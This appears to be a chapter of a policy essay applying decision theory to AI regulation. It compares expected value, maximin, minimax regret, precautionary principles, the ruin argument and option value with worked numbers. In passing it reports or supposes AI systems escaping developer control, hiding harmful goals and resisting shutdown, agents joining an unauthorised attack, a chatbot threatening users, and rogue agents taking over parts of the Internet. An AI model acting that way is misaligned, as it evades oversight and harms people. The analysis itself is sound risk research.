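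### Objections to expected value

The obvious objection is that nobody can defend the probabilities. Forecasters whose dates for AGI differ by decades are unlikely to agree on whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 8.5 per cent. The threshold also depends on guesses about how bad the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad under Permit and Mixed, the threshold for switching to Restrict would fall to about 0.9 per cent, and even the more optimistic set of probabilities would favour Restrict.

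Defenders of expected utility reply that the alternatives lead to inconsistent choices. Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must act as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. One common condition is that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of regrets either violates this condition or amounts to minimising expected cost. Anyone who rejects probabilities must accept some inconsistency of this kind or argue that the conditions are too strict.

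### Objections to maximin

Maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are. Anderson and Zachary point out that it is equivalent to expected utility with risk aversion taken to its extreme, where only the worst scenario matters as long as its probability is above zero. Some philosophers therefore defend maximin as a basis for precaution only under special conditions.

Maximin can also choose an option because of a trivial difference in payoffs. Suppose a fourth state is added to the original three, in which a company abroad causes a catastrophe that no domestic policy can prevent. Restrictions do slight harm and no good in this state, so the payoffs are set at −1,000 for Permit, −1,001 for Mixed and −1,002 for Restrict. Maximin now picks Permit, the riskiest option in the table, because its worst payoff is one point higher than that of Mixed. Minimax regret still picks Restrict, because the regrets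 in the new state are only 0, 1 and 2.

Another objection to maximin is that it can make evidence irrelevant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* finds that under maximin a planner keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show, as critics since Savage have complained. That would be a problem for supporters of caution who want developers to show that their systems are safe, because no evidence would ever be enough. The theorem is about a particular class of treatment problems, and it carries over to AI only if no possible test could rule out the worst case. But some advocates of caution believe this about the most advanced systems, so they are in effect asking for a permanent ban.

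### Objections to minimax regret

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends minimax regret on the grounds that an option with small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state. The rule also suits public bodies because, as Anderson and Zachary observe, a clear-cut procedure protects them from suspicions of favouritism when their decisions have large financial consequences for particular firms. Britain's National Grid, for example, has used the rule to choose which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

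Anderson and Zachary also compared minimax regret with minimax cost, the equivalent of maximin for costs, on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. With costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average cost was about 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax cost. The advantage is small, and costs drawn this way are very different from a table with one enormous loss.

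The main weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on the menu, the set of available options. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) includes the menu in its definition of regret for this reason. Adding a fourth option, Race, to the original table shows this dependence. Under Race, the government pays companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with payoffs of 500 in the benign state, −1,000 in the troublesome state and −3,000 in a catastrophe. None of the three rules would choose Race under either set of probabilities.

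But 500 is now the best payoff in the benign state, so the regret of Restrict there rises from 80 to 480. The regret of Mixed there rises from 30 to 430, which is now its largest regret. The minimax regret choice changes from Restrict to Mixed because of an option nobody should take.

This makes minimax regret open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in some scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitable costs. All three options in the original table meet that condition, so a lobbyist who could propose any alternative could make any of the three win. Comparing each option with the median option instead of the best one gives some protection, but changes what the rule measures.

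The result can also depend on whether officials take decisions together or one at a time. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical, independent projects. Each has a largest regret of 3 if it goes ahead and 4 if it does not, so a planner who looks at them separately approves both. When the planner considers them together, the largest regret is 6 for approving both, 8 for neither and 4 for exactly one, so the planner approves only one. A regulator that judged AI products one by one could similarly approve more of them than if it judged them as a group.

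Some people don't regard dependence on the menu of options as a fault, because how much a government has given up depends on what it could have done instead. The economist Jörg Stoye has derived minimax regret from eight axioms that allow for this dependence. Someone who accepts those axioms still needs a fair way to decide which options to include.

### Using a range of probabilities

Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise between using exact probabilities and using none. Planners state only what they can agree on, such as that an extreme scenario is less likely than an ordinary one, and then guard against the worst probabilities consistent with those statements.

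Suppose officials agree that the troublesome state has a 30 per cent chance and that catastrophe has between a 1 and a 10 per cent chance. The lowest expected payoff within that range is −55 for Permit, 8 for Mixed and 14.5 for Restrict, so a cautious version of expected value, which maximises this figure, favours Restrict. The highest expected regret is 119 for Permit, 56 for Mixed and 56.7 for Restrict, so a rule that minimises it narrowly favours Mixed.

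Using a range of probabilities prevents one very unlikely scenario from determining the decision, which partly answers the objection to maximin. The rules still conflict, however, and officials still have to agree on where the range ends. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* refines the idea by giving less weight to less credible sets of probabilities.

### Manski's case for a mixture

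So far we have assumed that the government must apply one option everywhere. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. He finds that minimax regret then favours a mixture whenever it is unclear which treatment is better.

Suppose a known option is worth *a*, while a new one is worth an unknown amount *x* between *L* and *H*, where *L* < *a* < *H*. The planner assigns a share *s* of the population to the new option and the rest to the known one. The result is worth (1 − *s*)*a* + *sx*.

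If the new option turns out to be better, the planner should have used it for everyone. The regret is (1 − *s*)(*x* − *a*), which is largest when *x* = *H*. If it turns out to be worse, the planner should not have used it at all. The regret is then *s*(*a* − *x*), which is largest when *x* = *L*. The largest regret overall is therefore the greater of these two quantities:

(1 − *s*)(*H* − *a*) and *s*(*a* − *L*)

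As *s* rises, the first quantity falls and the second grows, so the greater of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (*H* − *a*)/(*H* − *L*)

With *a* = 0, *L* = −10 and *H* = 30, the new option's share is 30/40, or 75 per cent. The regret is then 7.5 whether the new option turns out well (0.25 × 30) or badly (0.75 × 10). Using the new option for everyone would risk a regret of 10, and avoiding it altogether would risk 30.

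Under maximin, by contrast, the planner assigns nobody to the new option, because its worst outcome, −10, is below 0. A planner who maximises expected value assigns everybody to it if its average value is above 0, and nobody if the average is below 0. This planner will diversify only if gains count for less as the total grows, just as a cautious investor spreads money across several assets. Manski's result under minimax regret doesn't depend on that assumption, and *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) extends the result to a large class of problems in which welfare does not rise linearly.

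Manski uses the result to criticise putting the burden of proof on an innovation. Doing so gives more weight to adopting something bad than to rejecting something good, and he sees no intrinsic reason for the difference. A supporter of caution can answer that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a missed benefit. The formula already takes that into account, since with *L* = −1,000 the new option's share falls from 75 per cent to about 3 per cent. However, the share never falls to zero as long as the new option might be better than the old one.

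The same reasoning changes the result for the three-state table, where minimax regret favoured Restrict only because the government had to choose one option for all activities. If the government could place some activities under Mixed and the others under Restrict, and each part produced its proportional share of the payoffs, the minimax-regret choice would be to place about 19 per cent under Mixed. This would reduce the largest regret from 80 to about 71.

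Manski illustrates a drawback of diversifying with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments. One is a cure, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If half the population gets each treatment, exactly half will live, whereas giving everyone the same treatment will save either everyone or no one. Minimax regret favours the even split, but Manski accepts that there are reasonable arguments for either policy.

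The choice between caution and a mixture depends largely on whether losing everyone is more than twice as bad as losing half. Suppose doctors think treatment A has a 70 per cent chance of being the cure and treatment B has a 30 per cent chance. If each life counts equally, giving A to everyone maximises the expected number of survivors. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the survival rate, so that the death of everyone is infinitely bad, the best policy gives A to 70 per cent of people and B to the rest.

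Some people also object that diversification treats equal people unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, even though they end up with different ones, and that democracies already accept this in random tax audits and jury selection. A mixture can also produce evidence about which option works, but his argument for it doesn't depend on this.

### When any exposure brings the whole loss

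The derivation assumes that halving the share under the new option halves the possible harm. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since fewer users means fewer people harmed. It would not be true of a system that could copy itself across the Internet and do the same damage however few people had been using it.

Suppose, then, that any positive share causes the entire loss if the new option is bad, with *a* = 0, *L* = −10 and *H* = 30 as before. A share of zero still has a largest regret of 30. For any positive share *s*, the regret is 30(1 − *s*) if the option is good and 10 if it is bad, so every share from two-thirds to 100 per cent has a largest regret of 10. Among these, 100 per cent is the best share because it dominates the others, gaining more if the option is good and losing no more if it is bad.

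If *L* is now −100, any positive share has a largest regret of 100, while avoiding the option has one of 30, so the best share is 0. If harm were proportional to the share, the formula would give 23 per cent. A partial rollout carries the full possible loss but only part of the possible gain, so in general the best share is 0 when the possible loss, *a* − *L*, is greater than the possible gain, *H* − *a*, and 1 when it is smaller.

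Indivisible harm therefore does not always favour caution. In the first example, it raises the best share from 75 to 100 per cent. It favours caution when the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, as most people would say of a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

Manski (2008) recognises related limits in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, stating that the minimax-regret allocation is always a mixture "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations" (moral duties that do not depend on consequences). A loss that is the same size at any positive share works like a large fixed cost.

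He also gives the example of carbon emissions, where governments can apply different rules to different emitters but cannot confine the effects to them, because everyone shares one climate. Unlike with indivisible harm, cutting half the emissions still prevents some warming, but people under the strict rules also suffer from emissions under the lax ones. Manski's *Social Planning with Partial Knowledge of Social Interactions* extends the analysis to cases where one person's outcome depends on the treatment others receive.

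Both difficulties can arise with the same AI system. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, it reduced the potential harm from careless or malicious users, since that harm grows with the number of users. The limit would give much less protection against a thief who stole the model from one tester's account and used it to attack everyone else.

### Robust decision-making

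Robust decision-making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts model how the policy might work and run the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions that make the policy fail, revise it and test it again. Mengesha argues that the more traditional practice of predicting first and acting afterwards goes wrong under deep uncertainty because people either cannot agree on a prediction and do nothing, or agree on one and are unprepared when it turns out to be wrong.

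Mengesha applies this thinking to the safety policies of frontier developers. These policies have clear triggers for deciding whether a company may release its own model, but offer little guidance for events that cross the usual categories. One of his examples is a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the danger is. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger it. Officials could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis.

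The method has its own arbitrary step, deciding what counts as acceptable. In the table with all four states, if an option is acceptable when it comes within 100 points of the best option in that state, Permit and Restrict are each acceptable in three states and Mixed in only two. If the margin is 400 points, Mixed is acceptable in all four and the others are still acceptable in three. Counting states also implicitly gives them equal weight.

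Monitoring can also be expensive. Mengesha notes that organisations must map the scenarios, choose warning signs and keep measuring them. False alarms reduce trust in the system, and harm can build up unnoticed when an alarm is missed. Without steady funding, organisations end up checking only occasionally, and warnings come too late.

Its advantage is that analysts can change the options as well as choose among them. Suppose they find that most of the loss under Mixed comes from a few uses of AI, such as unsupervised control of power grids, and that banning those uses lowers the benign payoff from 70 to 50 but improves the payoff in an AI catastrophe from −400 to −60. In the original three-state table, the largest regret of Mixed would fall from 380 to 50. Minimax regret would then favour Mixed over Restrict, as would expected value, even with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Maximin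 would still favour Restrict, because its worst payoff is −20, compared with −60 for Mixed.

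## When does uncertainty justify precaution?

Precaution means restricting an activity because of harm that is plausible but not yet demonstrated. Governments usually justify it with the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in treaties and laws around the world. People use that name for rules that would require very different things of an AI company.

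### The weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is not yet certain. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, officials can still weigh the cost of a measure against the harm it prevents.

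A strong version of the precautionary principle came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The statement, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment. It also calls for a democratic process and a look at every alternative. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that the strong version also drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible.

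OpenAI acted on something like the weak version in August 2026, when it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Under the strong version, OpenAI would have had to prove the model safe before developing it further.

In *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, Kyler applies the Wingspread statement to AI and calls for rigorous evaluation of the dangers before companies go ahead. His concerns range from weapons without direct human control to AI's energy use. A regulator couldn't tell from such a broad rule how much more proof to demand for the weapons than for the energy use.

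### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every option. For example, nobody can prove that either permitting or banning an AI system that designs drugs is harmless. If a regulator permits it, someone may use it to design a poison, and if the regulator bans it, patients may die for lack of a drug it would have found.

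Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. These habits may explain why many people fear AI, but they would not make the fear mistaken.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs replies that the strong version is a rule about who must produce the evidence, not a requirement to eliminate all risk. It gives firms a reason to study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. In drug licensing, for example, a manufacturer has to test a drug before selling it, but regulators approve many drugs with known side effects. This avoids paralysis because the burden falls on the manufacturer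 and not on every possible decision, though someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) avoids paralysis by narrowing the principle's scope. He recommends maximin only when four conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, the other options could end unacceptably, and all the outcomes they consider are realistic. The drug-designing system fails the condition about gains because patients care a great deal about a cure, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply and officials can weigh the costs and benefits in the usual way.

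That condition is also the hardest to meet for advanced AI, since a healthy, wealthy person and a dying one may value its benefits very differently. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's approach. It argues that a handful of practices in navigation capture people's intuitions about precaution better than a single principle, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

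Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires precautions to pass two tests of proportionality. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also count against it. Officials should then choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. Suppose the principle says to prevent anything with a realistic chance of killing a billion people. A ban on advanced AI would be consistent unless the ban itself had a realistic chance of killing that many, for example by starting a war. Whether Sunstein's objection applies to the ban is therefore a factual question about the ban's effects.

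Sunstein himself accepts precaution in extreme cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, because people sometimes underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses and politicians delay action when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood pay to keep the ability to prevent them later. Sunstein and his critics therefore disagree less about extinction than about everyday hazards.

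### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a mathematical argument for treating extreme harms differently from other harms. They define ruin as a loss from which nobody can recover, as when a gambler loses all his money and cannot keep playing. If an activity carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and it approaches zero over longer periods. People who accept a small risk as a one-off tend to accept the next one for the same reason, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

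This conclusion holds only if the risk recurs and doesn't shrink fast enough. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98 per cent. The risk from AI might shrink like this if the danger came mainly from one transition, after which people had learned to control the technology. It would persist if companies kept releasing stronger models, each with a fresh 1 per cent risk. Ten such releases would carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent.

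Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any chance of it, however small, would then outweigh any finite benefit. But if every policy has some chance of causing extinction, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and we cannot use expected loss to rank them. A more useful rule would be to choose the policy with the lowest total probability of ruin, but this requires estimating those probabilities, which the infinite-harm argument was meant to avoid.

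They argue that the less people trust their models, the more cautious they should be. Suppose the effects of a technology follow a bell curve, with ruin four standard deviations below the average, so that its probability is about 0.003 per cent. If people realise they know less than they thought and double the standard deviation, ruin is only two standard deviations below the average, and its probability rises to about 2.3 per cent. Very good outcomes become more likely too, but they cannot bring back a species that has died out. The argument assumes that greater doubt leaves the average unchanged. Someone who also came to expect better results on average might reasonably become less cautious.

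Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for harms that can spread through a whole system and where the worst single event can do more damage than all the others combined. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can interbreed with wild plants and enter much of the food supply, but not to limited use of nuclear power, because accidents are local and engineers have studied them thoroughly. They believe analysts can tell whether harm could spread by looking at how connected a system is, without knowing what the harm will be. By that test, a faulty diagnostic tool in one hospital would call for ordinary risk management, while a model that could copy itself across the Internet would call for precaution.

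The same argument can also support diversity. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading pollution across many unrelated pollutants, so that a mistake about one cannot ruin everything. If the sources of harm are correlated, they recommend reducing total exposure instead. A government could therefore encourage many approaches to AI whose failures would be local and separate, while forbidding the few that could ruin everyone.

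### Four premises about advanced AI

The case for restraining advanced AI needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe.
2. People could not reverse the catastrophe.
3. Restraint would not itself be catastrophic.
4. Governments can achieve restraint.

If all four premises are true, governments should restrain development of the most advanced systems until developers show that the systems are safe. None of the premises includes a probability of catastrophe, which is the argument's main attraction when experts cannot agree on one.

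### Is catastrophe plausible?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) consider catastrophe almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose a system's goals precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system far more capable than people to pursue some other goal, take the resources people need and defeat any attempt to stop it.

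The argument for precaution requires only that this be a realistic possibility. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this more modest case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warning that nobody yet knows how to make sure very capable AI behaves safely and that safety research is lagging. There is also evidence for parts of the scenario. Models have acquired hostile tendencies from narrow training, and hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without authorisation.

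A sceptic can accept this evidence and still find extinction far-fetched, because an AI system would have to acquire a harmful goal, hide it, gain enough power to act on it and overcome human resistance. If each step had a 30 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8 per cent. Few people would dismiss a 0.8 per cent chance of extinction. To bring it below one in a million, four equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 3 per cent or less, so the sceptic has to explain why at least some of the steps are very unlikely.

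Warnings from AI companies are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the companies may have other motives. In *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, September 2026), the economic commentator Martin Wolf writes that a cynic might suspect AI leaders of wanting a rest from an expensive race, a cosy cartel with friendly regulators, or a way to forestall outside regulation. Wolf still supports a slowdown because he thinks it is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

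Wolf adds that people need not fear extinction to agree with him, since a takeover of large parts of the Internet by rogue agents would be bad enough. This lesser catastrophe is much more plausible, but society could probably recover from it, so the ruin argument would no longer apply. Officials would have to compare the damage with the cost of preventing it.

### Would it be irreversible?

Extinction is irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues fear that people could also permanently lose control of AI without dying out. For lesser harms, the case for acting early depends on how quickly they grow. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the cost of early action often just adds up. Suppose a fault affects ten systems and the number doubles every week. After ten weeks it affects 10,240 systems, but ten weeks of extra safety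 checks cost only ten times as much as one week. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators tighten safety standards based on interim results from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, rather than wait for the final report.

Kolt and colleagues compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows much about the disease. Waiting for better information can therefore weaken the case for intervening. This reasoning depends on AI systems being connected, and Kolt and colleagues accept that systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks.

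However, small disasters may come before large ones. In one of the futures Wolf describes, a survivable disaster forces governments to act, as thalidomide led Britain to regulate drugs in the 1960s. In that case, society can survive its mistakes and learn from them. But the warning would have to come early enough for governments to pass and enforce new rules. If AI advances as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, governments might have only months to do this.

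### Could restraint itself be catastrophic?

Restraint would leave people with the AI they already have, and they could still get most of the delayed growth later. How dangerous restraint is depends on how governments impose it. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect when AI reaches specified abilities. They would also require developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They accept that governments might have to bomb a data centre that defied the treaty, and bombing one in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. Enforcement on that scale would also give the enforcers great power, which they could abuse.

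In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept in theory that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs a large finite gain, but they doubt that AI's risks are "more infinite" than its benefits. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. It could also make society richer, and a richer society might spend more on preventing catastrophes.

Suppose other dangers give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Without advanced AI, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90.5 per cent. If building AI carries a one-time 2 per cent risk of extinction but then halves the yearly risk from other dangers, the chance of surviving the century is 0.98 × 0.9995<sup>100</sup>, or about 93.2 per cent. Building it would then be the more cautious choice. If AI left the other dangers unchanged, the chance would be only 88.7 per cent.

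A ten-year delay could raise the chance of surviving the century further, to about 93.7 per cent, if it reduced the risk of building AI from 2 to 1 per cent. With numbers like these, the benefits that Winter and Bullock describe are a strong argument against a permanent ban but not against a pause that makes AI safer.

Winter and Bullock also rely on a rule of thumb, which they admit is rough, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. The historical record cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. The record is therefore better evidence about technologies whose failures people can survive.

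### Can governments achieve restraint?

Supporters of restraint can point to banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which Wolf cites as dangerous industries that governments rightly regulate. Training the most capable models also takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Wolf reports that two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to work towards an AI Cooperation Treaty when they met in September 2026. Axios reported that month that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is much less than a treaty.

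Wolf expects little to happen, because the companies cannot restrain themselves and governments will use national security as an excuse. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance that the United States or Europe will soon adopt a treaty against frontier development, or even a moratorium on building data centres. They also expect that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research, so restrictions in democracies alone might not reduce the long-term danger. They propose instead that governments spend heavily on expertise, information and legal powers now, and regulate later if the need becomes clear.

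A low chance of success makes an attempt less valuable, but not worthless. If a treaty would remove a 5 per cent risk of extinction but has only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, attempting it reduces the risk by 1 percentage point. Judged by survival alone, the attempt is worth making unless it adds more than 1 point of risk in some other way, such as by causing a war or a secret race. A bombing campaign therefore needs a much better chance of success than talks do, because it is more likely to cause a war.

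### How much risk would growth and longer lives justify?

People can also support precaution because they dislike large gambles, even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this dislike of risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much difference a dislike of risk makes.

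In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly extinction risk, δ. Society chooses how many years to run it. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* ≤ *g*

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. If δ is 2 per cent, it should stop when *v* reaches 5, which means it should never start. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration.

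The value of a year of life, *v*, rises as people get richer, and it rises faster when their risk aversion, γ, is higher, because extra consumption then loses its appeal more quickly. When γ is 1, *v* increases only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. That means running the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so *v* reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57. That takes only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

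In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk that society should accept in return for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
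|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because the satisfaction people can get from consuming more is limited. Saving lives justifies much more. In Jones's model, each future year of life counts about 2 per cent less than the year before, half of that because of mortality, so all future years add up to 1/0.02, or 50. If AI halves mortality, the rate falls to 1.5 per cent and the total rises to about 67. A chance at 67 is worth more than a certain 50 if the risk of losing everything is below 25 per cent. Most of the acceptable risk in the columns with lower mortality therefore comes from longer lives, at least when γ is 2 or 3.

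This is the best quantitative support for the claim that forgone benefits may be as large as the risks. But it counts the whole fall in mortality as a benefit of the dangerous AI. Suppose safer, more specialised AI could reduce mortality from 1 to 0.6 per cent without any risk of extinction. The dangerous AI would then add only the last 0.1 percentage point, and the longer lives alone would justify an extinction risk of about 6 per cent instead of 25.

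Caring more about future generations doesn't always favour caution either. When Jones gives the future much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if mortality stays the same. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because future people would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he acknowledges that their view could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk.

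The 2023 model leaves out spending on safety, which Jones (2025) examines in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At the values Americans place on their lives, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP each year, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is worthwhile even if the benefits to future generations are ignored. One country could spend this money without a treaty, so the objection that its rivals would carry on regardless is much weaker against safety spending than against a ban.

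## Should society wait for evidence or gather it by using AI?

Governments can choose when to act as well as how strictly. Postponing a decision may make sense if they expect to know more in a few years, but AI systems will keep spreading in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

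### Rules that produce evidence

When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that AI rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that demanding strong evidence before passing any rules can stop people from collecting it.

Much of the evidence is inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues write that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Engineers who suspect a fault therefore have a reason not to record it, so regulators who later ask for evidence may find none.

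Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing a certain kind of model is a substantive rule, while process rules include duties to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would improve understanding.

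Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise may not disagree with them much. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, and registering a model commits a government to very little. Rules that mix process and substance are harder cases. Requiring an independent risk assessment is a process rule, but if a government forbids release until the assessor is satisfied, it has also imposed a substantive rule. Governments also have to decide which developers to cover. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small firms, but Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor guide to danger.

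Process rules can only reveal what developers already know or can find out. Some harms may become visible only with time or after many people have used a system.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out why people who expect to learn more should be reluctant to do something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a natural area, which a government can postpone but cannot undo. The benefit of keeping such a choice open until more is known is called option value. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome gains from being able to act on new information.

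Suppose a society can adopt an AI technology now or one period later. There is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is safe, in which case it earns 4 in each period of use. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case adopting it causes a total loss of 30 that nobody can undo. Adopting now is worth

0.8 × (4 + 4) − 0.2 × 30 = 0.4

This is positive, so a society that had to choose between now and never would adopt.

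Now suppose that society will learn by the second period whether the technology is safe, even if no one uses it. If society waits, it gives up one period's earnings but adopts the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, which is eight times the value of adopting now.

Even perfect information isn't always worth waiting for. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent, adopting now would be worth 4.2 and waiting 3.6. With these payoffs, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above 4/34, or about 12 per cent.

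But waiting is worth 0 if society can learn the truth only by using AI. After waiting, it would know no more than before, and adopting for the one remaining period would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30, or −2.8, so it would never adopt.

A trial could help. Suppose society uses the technology at a tenth of full scale in the first period, and this is enough to reveal any harm. If the harm scales with the trial, the trial is worth

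0.8 × (0.4 + 4) − 0.2 × 3 = 2.92

If the harm is indivisible, as it might be for a system that could copy itself across the Internet, the trial is worth 0.8 × 4.4 − 0.2 × 30, or −2.48.

### Rules can be hard to undo

The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that favour opposite decisions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But firms cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to delay requiring the investment.

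AI regulation has sunk costs too. Governments have to set up agencies, companies have to hire compliance staff, and firms that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it. Developers may also drop projects they expect a future rule to hurt. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent when it seemed that product liability might extend to them.

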